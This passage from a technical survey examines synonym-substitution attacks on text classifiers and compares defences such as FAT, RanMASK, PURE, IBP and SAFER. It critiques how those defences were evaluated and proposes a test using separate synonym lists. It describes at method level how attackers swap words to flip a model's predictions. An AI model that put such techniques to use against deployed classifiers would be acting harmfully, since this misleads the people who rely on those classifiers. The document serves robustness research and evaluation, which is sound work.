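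| Bound $\epsilon$ | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| none | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Under TextFooler, FreeLB's accuracy rises from 30.5% with the tightest bound on the shift's length to 45.8% with no bound. A bound of 1 gives the same results as no bound because the shift never gets that long. Under BERT-Attack, loosening the bound doesn't improve FreeLB's accuracy.

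PGD gets most of its improvement by $\epsilon = 0.1$. Its accuracy of 45.2% under TextFooler may be a misprint, because that figure and the attack's printed success rate of 55.3% together imply an impossible accuracy of 101% before the attack. If the success rate is correct, the accuracy under attack is about 42.6%, slightly below the result at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Accuracy under attack rises with the number of steps until it peaks, at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without a bound, and then declines. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. They tuned their settings on development data, and if they chose the step count by accuracy under attack, their choice depended indirectly on the attackers' synonyms. Tuning can therefore make a defence depend on a particular attack even if the defence needs no synonym set.

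### Fast Adversarial Training

Long searches are slow because PGD with $T$ search steps needs $T+1$ backward passes for each text, $T$ to find the shift and one to update the model. Yang and colleagues report that ten-step PGD takes about two hours for one pass through the IMDB training data with BERT on a single graphics card. Their Fast Adversarial Training (FAT) takes one search step, so it needs two backward passes per text.

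The method relies on two measurements, each on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. Yang and colleagues compared the shifts found by one step with those found by several, and the signs agreed in over 90% of the coordinates, whereas unrelated shifts would agree in about half. They also found that the shifts for the same review in successive epochs (passes through the training data) agreed in 77% to 97% of the coordinates.

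FAT therefore starts each search in the direction it found for the same text in the previous epoch. If $\delta'$ is the old shift, $n$ the number of words and $d$ the number of coordinates per word, the new shift is

$$\delta_0 = \frac{u \odot \operatorname{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_{\delta_0} \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_{\delta_0} \mathcal{L}\|}.$$

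Here $u$ holds random numbers between 0 and 0.05, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. There is no projection. Yang and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a shift of length at most 0.25.

On IMDB, BERT with FAT had a clean accuracy of 95.0%. Its accuracy was 70.8% under TextFooler, 55.1% under BERT-Attack and 75.0% under TextBugger. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler for all the datasets. QNLI contains pairs of sentences, and DBPEDIA contains texts on 14 topics.

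| Model and dataset | Undefended | PGD | Best rival | FAT | Source of the best rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 40.5 (Flooding-X) | 70.8 | copied |
| BERT, AG News | 20.5 | 37.2 | 42.4 (Flooding-X) | 62.3 | copied |
| BERT, QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 32.3 (TA-VAT) | 48.3 | own run |
| BERT, DBPEDIA | 19.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 (PGD) | 92.0 | own run |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 14.5 | 49.4 | 66.8 (TA-VAT) | 74.4 | own run |

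Yang and colleagues copied most of the baseline results for BERT on the first three datasets from the 2022 paper on Flooding-X, a defence that keeps the training loss from reaching zero. The copied results may understate how well the rival defences perform. On IMDB, FAT leads by 30.3 points with BERT, where all the rival results are copied, but by only 7.6 with RoBERTa, where Yang and colleagues ran the rivals themselves. Some of this difference may come from the model. But Flooding-X also raises BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB to 97.5% in the copied results, 2.5 points above ordinary training, while it didn't raise RoBERTa's at all in Yang and colleagues' own run.

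The comparison also matches the methods on training time, not on number of epochs. FAT ran for 30 epochs and five-step PGD for 10, so each used 60 backward passes per text. After 10 epochs, FAT's accuracy under TextFooler was 37.8% on IMDB, 37.1% on AG News and 29.1% on QNLI. The AG News and QNLI results are about the same as PGD's. When both methods trained for 30 epochs on IMDB, PGD did slightly better than FAT with a random start and slightly worse than the complete method, but took about three times as long. FAT's main advantage is therefore speed, and most of its robustness comes from the extra epochs this allows.

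Starting from the previous epoch's direction adds between 1.2 and 3.5 points under TextFooler on the four datasets with BERT. With 800 attacked texts per dataset, any one of these gains could be due to chance. On AG News, a random start did slightly better under the other two attacks.

As with FreeLB++, allowing perturbations that are too large makes the model less robust. FAT's accuracy under TextFooler is highest at $\epsilon = 0.2$, changes little between 0.1 and 0.4, and falls well below its peak at larger values. FAT also gives little protection against rephrasing. Under MAYA, an attack that rewrites whole sentences as well as replacing words, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 8.8% with FAT and 4.3% without it. The protection is probably weak because a shift in embedding space keeps the number and order of the words, while rephrasing changes both.

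### Shifts that lead to no real word

Wang and Lin note that researchers often blame the limited success of norm-bounded training on shifts that match no real text.

A short calculation shows why the ball can still protect against real substitutions. If an attacker replaces $w$ with $u$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding, the loss changes by approximately

$$g \cdot (v(u) - v(w)) \ \leq\ \|g\|\ \|v(u)-v(w)\|.$$

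The right-hand side is the increase along the most harmful direction. Training that keeps this increase small also limits the harm from every real word at the same distance, whether or not it appears in a synonym set. However, the approximation holds only near the original vector, and a real synonym may lie far outside the search region.

The drawback is that training covers shifts that no attacker can make. If the gradient has length 2 and a synonym is at distance 1, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2. If the direction to the synonym is at 80 degrees to the gradient, the actual rise is only $2\cos 80° \approx 0.35$. A defender can also penalise the squared gradient norm, $\|g\|^2$, directly. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), such regularisation usually takes less computation than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted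 attacks.

Knowing the right directions helps a great deal when the synonym list matches the attack's, as it did in the original tests of ASCC, but later results with a different set-up favour the ball. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, trained BERT with DNE and with PGD on six datasets, following the set-up of the benchmark's library. DNE was less accurate than PGD on all six datasets under TextBugger, and on four under each of TextFooler and PWWS. Its clean accuracy was also lower on all six, by between 1.4 and 11.0 points. Defenders in the library use GloVe neighbours, so DNE probably trained on a different list from the attackers' here too. A hull built from the wrong synonyms can waste effort on directions without words, as the ball does.

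Norm-bounded training looks worse in Wang and Lin's own results. On SST-2, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.6% to 8.7%. Temperature scaling, which changes training to make the model's predictions less confident, did better than the norm-bounded methods. Wang and Lin suggest that embedding shifts lead models to overfit to particular attack patterns. But they used five search steps and four epochs, and the results for FreeLB++ and FAT suggest that both numbers are too low. Their test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of shifting embeddings in directions that don't correspond to words.

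### RanMASK

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence called RanMASK. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the benchmark. RanMASK makes many copies of the input and, in each copy, replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. It then classifies every copy and outputs the most common label. The classifier is also trained on masked texts, so it learns to classify from few words.

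In their example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". RanMASK keeps three of the five words in each copy. Of five copies, the classifier labels three positive, one negative and one neutral, so the vote is positive.

The method works if most copies lose enough of the attacker's words. Take a news item of 44 words with 90% of them masked, so that four remain. If the attacker has changed four words, the share of copies that contain none of them is

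$$\binom{40}{4} \Big/ \binom{44}{4} = 67\%.$$

When an attacker changes 13 words, the most that the benchmark allows, 23% of RanMASK's masked copies contain none of the changed words, but a copy with one or two of them may still get the right label. This calculation doesn't depend on which replacements the attacker chose, so RanMASK can also counter misspellings.

Masking removes useful words too. The table gives the clean accuracy of RoBERTa with RanMASK, in percent.

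| Words masked | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 84.3 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 49.6 |

A news item usually has many words that point to its topic, so the classifier can do without most of them. In a one-sentence review, the sentiment may depend on a single word such as "love". With 90% masking on SST-2, the model did no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues used only 30% masking on SST-2 when they tested against attacks.

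With 90% masking on AG News, voting raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 15.8% to 55.1%, while averaging the raw scores raised it to 42.7%. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which averages the scores, BERT with RanMASK reached 37.9% under TextFooler. Under BERT-Attack it reached 49.5%, the best result of any defence on AG News. However, its clean accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 94.5% for undefended BERT.

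As with SAFER, the benchmark gives a reason to distrust the results with voting. When only 5% of the words were masked, about two per news item, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.5% with averaged scores and 68.6% with voting. Such light masking leaves nearly all the attacker's changes in place, so the higher accuracy with voting must come mostly from the attack's weakness against votes.

### Removing a principal component

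The defence introduced by Wang and colleagues, called PURE, changes the network's representation of the text and then uses ordinary training. Let $X$ now be the matrix of vectors that the last layer of BERT produces, with one row per token. PURE finds the unit vector $v_1$ along which the rows have the largest total squared length, and removes that component from every row:

$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\, v_1^{\top}.$$

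For two tokens with vectors $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the main direction is $(1,0)$. Removing it leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which keeps the difference between the tokens but not the part they share. PURE then combines the token vectors into one vector for the text, using a form of attention without trainable weights. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a few dominant directions give attackers an easy way to change a prediction, and that spreading the vectors more evenly removes it.

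These are their accuracies for BERT on SST-2, in percent.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| DNE | 86.7 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 19.7 |
| PGD | 91.2 | 12.6 | 36.6 | 22.3 |
| PURE | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |

Component removal accounts for only part of PURE's robustness. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 10.3% with removal alone, 16.1% with the attention step alone, and 30.4% with both. PURE finds the main direction with a randomised algorithm. When Wang and colleagues used an exact calculation instead, accuracy fell to 24.5% on SST-2, and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases. They suggest that the randomness makes it harder for attackers to find effective changes. If so, some of the measured robustness may come from noisy scores that mislead the search, and a more patient attacker might overcome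 it.

The comparison also leaves out FreeLB++ and FAT, so PURE's lead over PGD doesn't show that it would beat norm-bounded training with larger perturbations and more epochs. On MRPC, PURE took only 1.2 times as long to train as an undefended model, while PGD took 3.3 times as long.

### Tests on large language models

PURE helps less with Qwen2.5, a generative model that Wang and colleagues tested at under a billion parameters. Removing one component raised its accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but didn't help under TextBugger or PWWS. Removing three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful changes spread over more directions in generative models than in BERT.

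Other recent work on classifiers mostly leaves out larger models. Yang and colleagues did not test FAT on them because of the cost. Wang and Lin excluded generative models after preliminary tests in which Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 classified unaltered texts less accurately than BERT.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, including the reward models used to train chatbots. One of its training methods takes a single gradient step within a ball around the embeddings, and one of its attacks replaces words with ones suggested by a masked language model. They conclude that current forms of adversarial training often fail to carry over to other attacks, and that combining several forms works better. But none of their training methods uses a synonym set, and the attacker edits an irrelevant or rejected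 text to raise its score, so the swaps don't need to preserve its meaning.

At least one defence for large models uses synonym lists again. *CluCERT* (2025) takes synonyms from WordNet and embedding similarity to certify a model's predictions. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same large language model once with the attacker's synonyms and once with a different list, as the 2021 benchmark did with BERT.

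## Certified defences and the choice of synonym set for a fair test

Certified defences still use a synonym list, but they prove that no combination of substitutions from it can change a prediction. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on robustness, while certified accuracy gives a lower bound that holds only for substitutions from the list.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the box around each word's synonyms and computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Let $c$ be the centre of the box and $r$ the vector of its half-widths. A linear layer $z \mapsto Wz + b$ turns them into the range

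$$Wc + b \ \pm\ |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. For a product of two uncertain numbers, as in an LSTM's gates, it multiplies the ends in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. A text gets a certificate if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

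A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. For example, a word at $(0,0)$ might have listed synonyms at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the score for the correct label minus the score for the other might be $s(z) = 2.5 - z_1 - z_2$. This difference is positive for all three words (2.5, 0.5 and 0.5). The box around them has its centre at $(1,1)$ and half-widths of 1, so IBP gives the range $0.5 \pm 2$, from −1.5 to 2.5. The text gets no certificate because the difference is negative near the corner $(2,2)$, where there is no word.

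Jia and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and IBP's bound on the worst-case loss, and widen the box gradually during training. Their CNN was certifiably correct on 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews, and its accuracy under the Genetic attack was 75.0%. The true share of reviews that it classifies correctly under every listed substitution lies between these two figures. For a CNN trained on randomly altered texts, the figures were 0.3% and 35.2%. Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Computing the 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the Genetic attack took over three hours.

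The certificate covers every point in the box, so it also holds for any unlisted word whose vector falls inside. IBP gives no bound on the score for a word whose vector falls outside the box.

### SAFER's random substitution

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gets a certificate from random substitutions, without access to the network's internals. For each word $x$, it follows synonym links from word to word and collects up to 100 linked words in a set $P_x$. It makes many copies of the text, replaces every word in each copy with a random member of that word's set, and returns the most common predicted label.

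If an attacker replaces $x$ with a listed synonym $x'$, SAFER samples from $P_{x'}$ instead of $P_x$. The certificate depends on how much these sets overlap in the worst case:

$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}.$$

Even if the attacker changes every word, no label's share of the copies can move by more than $1 - \prod_i q_{x_i}$. The prediction is safe if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than twice this amount. Suppose 20 words in a review have an overlap of 0.99 and all the others have an overlap of 1. The shares can move by up to $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$, so the correct label needs a lead of more than about 36 percentage points. SAFER estimates the shares from a sample, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

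In a group of fewer than 100 linked words, every word has the same set $P$, so swapping one for another changes nothing. The certificate therefore also covers words that are linked only through a chain. But the set for a word outside the group may share no words with $P_x$. The shares could then move by up to 100 points, so the formula gives no guarantee.

SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. Ye and colleagues conclude that its accuracy under attack must be at least that high, and contrast this with undefended BERT's 20.1% under TextFooler. Their conclusion holds only for attackers who stay within SAFER's synonym table. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where the attack and defence used separate synonym lists, SAFER reached 39.5% under TextFooler on IMDB, although the benchmark averaged scores, whereas the certificate applies to a vote. Ye and colleagues leave the "out-of-list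 attack" to future work. They mention adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set, but call this naive. The placeholder would help with words the model doesn't know, but not with a familiar word missing from one particular list.

### Pulling synonyms together

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, make the box smaller by changing the word vectors. For each word $w$, they minimise

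$$\Big\| \max_{u \in S_w} |v(w) - v(u)| \Big\|_1 \;-\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{n} \min\big( \|v(w) - v(n)\|_1,\ \alpha \big) + \alpha.$$

The first term adds up, over all coordinates, the distance to the furthest synonym in that coordinate. The sum runs over $M$ randomly chosen non-synonyms $n$ and pushes them away until they are at distance $\alpha = 10$. Without it, all words could move so close together that the classifier could no longer tell them apart.

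In the two-dimensional example, the first term is $2 + 2 = 4$. If training moves the synonyms to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the first term falls to 2 and IBP's range for the score becomes $1.5 \pm 1$. The lowest score in that range is 0.5, so the text is certified. But an unlisted word at $(3,0)$ still has a score of −0.5 if training leaves it in place. Certified accuracy can therefore rise without the model being better protected against that word.

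The table gives certified accuracy in percent for the same type of CNN. Yelp is a dataset of business reviews. The IBP results come from the researchers' own, better-tuned version.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| New embeddings, ordinary training | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| New embeddings and IBP | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

Combining the two methods adds 8.05 points on IMDB. The embeddings alone, followed by one epoch of ordinary training, come within 4.4 points of IBP on IMDB and slightly exceed it on Yelp. Dong and colleagues had found something similar when they moved ASCC's vectors into ordinary models, though they measured accuracy under attack.

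### Training on part of the list

Wang and colleagues also tested substitutions that the defender had not seen. For each word with $n$ synonyms, they picked $\lceil \gamma n \rceil$ at random for training and then computed certificates over the complete list. They varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7. A word with eight synonyms keeps one at 0.1, four at 0.5 and six at 0.7.

IBP's certified accuracy fell rapidly as $\gamma$ decreased, while that of the new embeddings with ordinary training fell less. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy at most values of $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues published only curves, so the exact losses are unknown. The accuracy axis of their IMDB plot starts at 60%. If no curve falls below that, IBP lost at most about 17 points compared with training on the complete list, the embeddings alone about 12, and the combination about 25. The SST-2 axis starts at 50%, so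 the same assumption gives limits of about 19, 17 and 27 points.

This experiment nearly isolates the effect of synonyms missing from the defender's list. The seen and unseen synonyms come from the same source and have the same average quality, whereas Li and colleagues changed both the source of the list and its overlap with the attacker's. However, the defender's list also gets shorter as $\gamma$ decreases.

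The test is milder than the values of $\gamma$ suggest. Because of the rounding, a word with only one synonym always keeps it. Synonym links are also often mutual, so if "costly" drops out of the list for "expensive", "expensive" may still be on the list for "costly", and the loss will pull the two together anyway. If both words have eight synonyms and the draws are independent, a pair disappears from both lists with probability $(4/8)^2 = 25\%$ at $\gamma = 0.5$. The other 75% of pairs still move together in training, which may be one reason the new embeddings worked well on unseen words.

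However, certified accuracy can fall even when the classifier still gets every text right. Unseen synonyms that training has not moved closer to the original word widen the box, which loosens IBP's bounds. The loss of actual robustness may therefore be smaller than the curves suggest.

Wang and colleagues did not include DNE or ASCC. Both also move listed synonyms together, so they might benefit from two-way links. But neither has a term that pulls in a whole list as directly as this loss does.

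### Certified methods from 2025 and 2026

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how strongly a network layer reacts to its input. Their Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) has an entry $M_{ij}$ that is at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ anywhere in the input domain. If the input shifts by $\delta$, output $i$ can change by at most

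$$\sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j|.$$

Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also penalises bounds on the second derivatives, because a layer that reacts weakly to a small shift may react strongly to a larger one.

For a CNN, the matrix depends only on the network's weights, so the penalty needs no synonym list. The bound also holds for any shift, so a defender could in principle use it to check an unlisted word. Yet both papers limit substitutions in the usual way, to at most eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. Bouri and Saoud themselves call it unrealistic to assume access to the attacker's synonym set, since attackers can use any synonyms they like.

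Neither paper reports how one model does against both the synonym set used in its training and a different one. Both use the PWWS, Genetic and PSO attacks. Both papers describe PWWS as drawing on WordNet, while the Genetic attack uses counter-fitted neighbours and PSO takes replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings down into basic units. If each attack kept its own source, two of the three used words from outside the stated set, but it is unclear whether the limit of eight neighbours also applied to the attacks.

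GBM may have been tested under a different set-up from its rivals. Both papers list the same results for rival defences as Yang and colleagues, whose 2022 tests used one shared synonym list throughout. On IMDB, each rival's accuracy differs by at most 1.8 points between PWWS and PSO. GBM's is 7.5 to 8.0 points higher under PSO, which would be odd if both attacks had used the same words. The tables also omit Yang and colleagues' own defence, Fast Triplet Metric Learning, which pulls synonyms together and pushes other words apart. It reached 81.1% under PWWS with a CNN on IMDB, compared with 76.3% for GBM.

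Both papers use the term "certified" misleadingly. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above IBP, but these figures exactly match the ones in their table for accuracy under the PSO attack. When one attack fails, other substitutions could still change the prediction. Bouri and colleagues also claim 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics, and that figure matches accuracy under PSO as well.

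S-GBT's 90.7% is also measured only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so its score over all texts would be about $0.907 \times 0.633 = 57\%$, compared with GBM's 67.3% on randomly sampled texts. After the same conversion, S-GBT is behind GBM in all twelve combinations of dataset, network and attack, although the paper reports it ahead in every one.

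### Is a shared list a fair test?

Supporters of a shared list can argue that a proof about "all substitutions" needs a definition of which substitutions count. A shared list also makes results easier to compare. When Yang and colleagues retested ASCC on IMDB with the usual eight neighbours, its accuracy under the Genetic attack and PWWS was within three points of the figures Dong and colleagues reported for both the CNN and the LSTM. Certified accuracy varies more when the conditions change. For CNNs trained with IBP on IMDB, Jia and colleagues reported 74.2%, Wang and colleagues reported 67.83%, and Ye and colleagues reported 79.74% with synonym sets built somewhat differently. Nobody has isolated the cause of these differences.

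Li and colleagues take the opposite view and give attackers and defenders separate lists, since a defender can't choose the attacker's words. Yang, Liu and He designed FAT to work without a list for the same reason. *Double Perturbation* (2021) gives some evidence that this matters. It found that BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacements, was more effective against robustly trained models, and suggests this may be because BAE uses words outside the counter-fitted list.

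A certificate holds if the defended list contains every word the attacker uses, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's exact list. With partial coverage, the share of attacks the certificate covers falls quickly as the attacker changes more words. If 80% of the attacker's replacements are on the defended list and the attacker changes four words at random, all four replacements are on the list in only $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of cases, and the certificate doesn't apply in the other 59%.

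A proof of robustness doesn't need a synonym list. RanMASK's guarantee holds for any replacement words, as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number. The set of texts the proof covers must still be stated, but it can be "any text with at most five changed words".

A shared list is therefore a sound way to test a proof or compare two training methods, but it gives only weak evidence about protection from a real attacker.

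### Whether the extra candidates are synonyms

Using different synonym sets for training and attack is a fair test only if the attacker's substitutions keep the meaning of the text. A defence shouldn't be marked down for leaving an antonym out of its training set.

People can judge whether a substitution preserves meaning, but the wording of the question matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when the texts share most of their words but mean different things. It proposes asking people how far they agree, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the meaning is preserved, and accepting a substitution only if the average score reaches a set threshold.

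*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that paid online raters tended to disagree that the attacks' word substitutions preserved meaning. This held for every attack tested, whether or not the raters saw the surrounding text. Taking the first 48 or 50 suggestions of a masked language model worked badly without a further check on word similarity, and a high sentence-similarity score did not guarantee the same meaning.

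This weakens the benchmark's BERT-Attack results in particular, because the benchmark relied on a sentence-similarity threshold. Some of the errors Li and colleagues counted against DNE and ASCC were probably on texts whose meaning had changed.

Counter-fitted lists do better but are far from perfect. *Double Perturbation* had annotators judge the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym substitution. The sentiment stayed the same in 85% of the original test texts and in 71% of nearby texts constructed to be vulnerable to a substitution. The sample was 100 successful attacks, so the 71% has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

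Counting invalid substitutions can make a classifier look much less robust than it is. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right and an attack flips 60 of them, leaving 30% accuracy. If 29% of the flipped texts have lost their original meaning, about 17 of the 60 successes are invalid. Accuracy under valid attacks could then be as high as 47%, but it would be lower if the attacker could also have flipped some of those 17 texts with valid substitutions.

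Human ratings cast doubt on many of the attacker's extra words, but also on some of the words that defenders train on and certify, so they don't settle the dispute in favour of the shared list. If a listed word changes the meaning of a text and the model keeps its prediction, the test counts that mistake as a success.

### A test with three degrees of overlap

The random split suggested earlier for the benchmark could be extended to test the same defence with shared, partly overlapping and separate synonym lists. The testers would first collect candidates for each word from several sources, such as counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and a masked language model. Raters would then read the candidates in real sentences and keep those that preserve the meaning. Suppose 16 synonyms remain for a word, and the testers number them in random order.

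| Condition | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Share of attacker's list covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1–8 | 1–8 | 100% |
| Partly overlapping | 1–8 | 5–12 | 50% |
| Separate | 1–8 | 9–16 | 0% |

The defender's list doesn't change, so the testers can use one trained model for all three conditions. Many words will have fewer than 16 valid synonyms, and the testers could use shorter lists with the same proportions for these words.

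The random split should apply to pairs of words. If "costly" is held out as a synonym of "expensive", "expensive" should also be held out as a synonym of "costly", or training may still pull the two together. The testers should repeat the split several times, since a single split might give the attacker unusually harmful words.

An undefended model and a synonym-free defence such as FreeLB++ would serve as controls. Their training doesn't depend on the defender's list, so if their accuracy changes between conditions, one attack list is harder than another. For DNE and ASCC, the main result would be how much of their gain over the undefended model remains when the overlap falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero. For certified defences, the testers could also compute certificates over each attack list, as Wang and colleagues did with the complete list.

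A random split gives the attacker words similar in kind to the defender's, so the test should include a fourth condition in which the two lists come from different sources. Raters would need to check a sample of the successful attacks in every condition, because a synonym that fits one sentence may not fit another.
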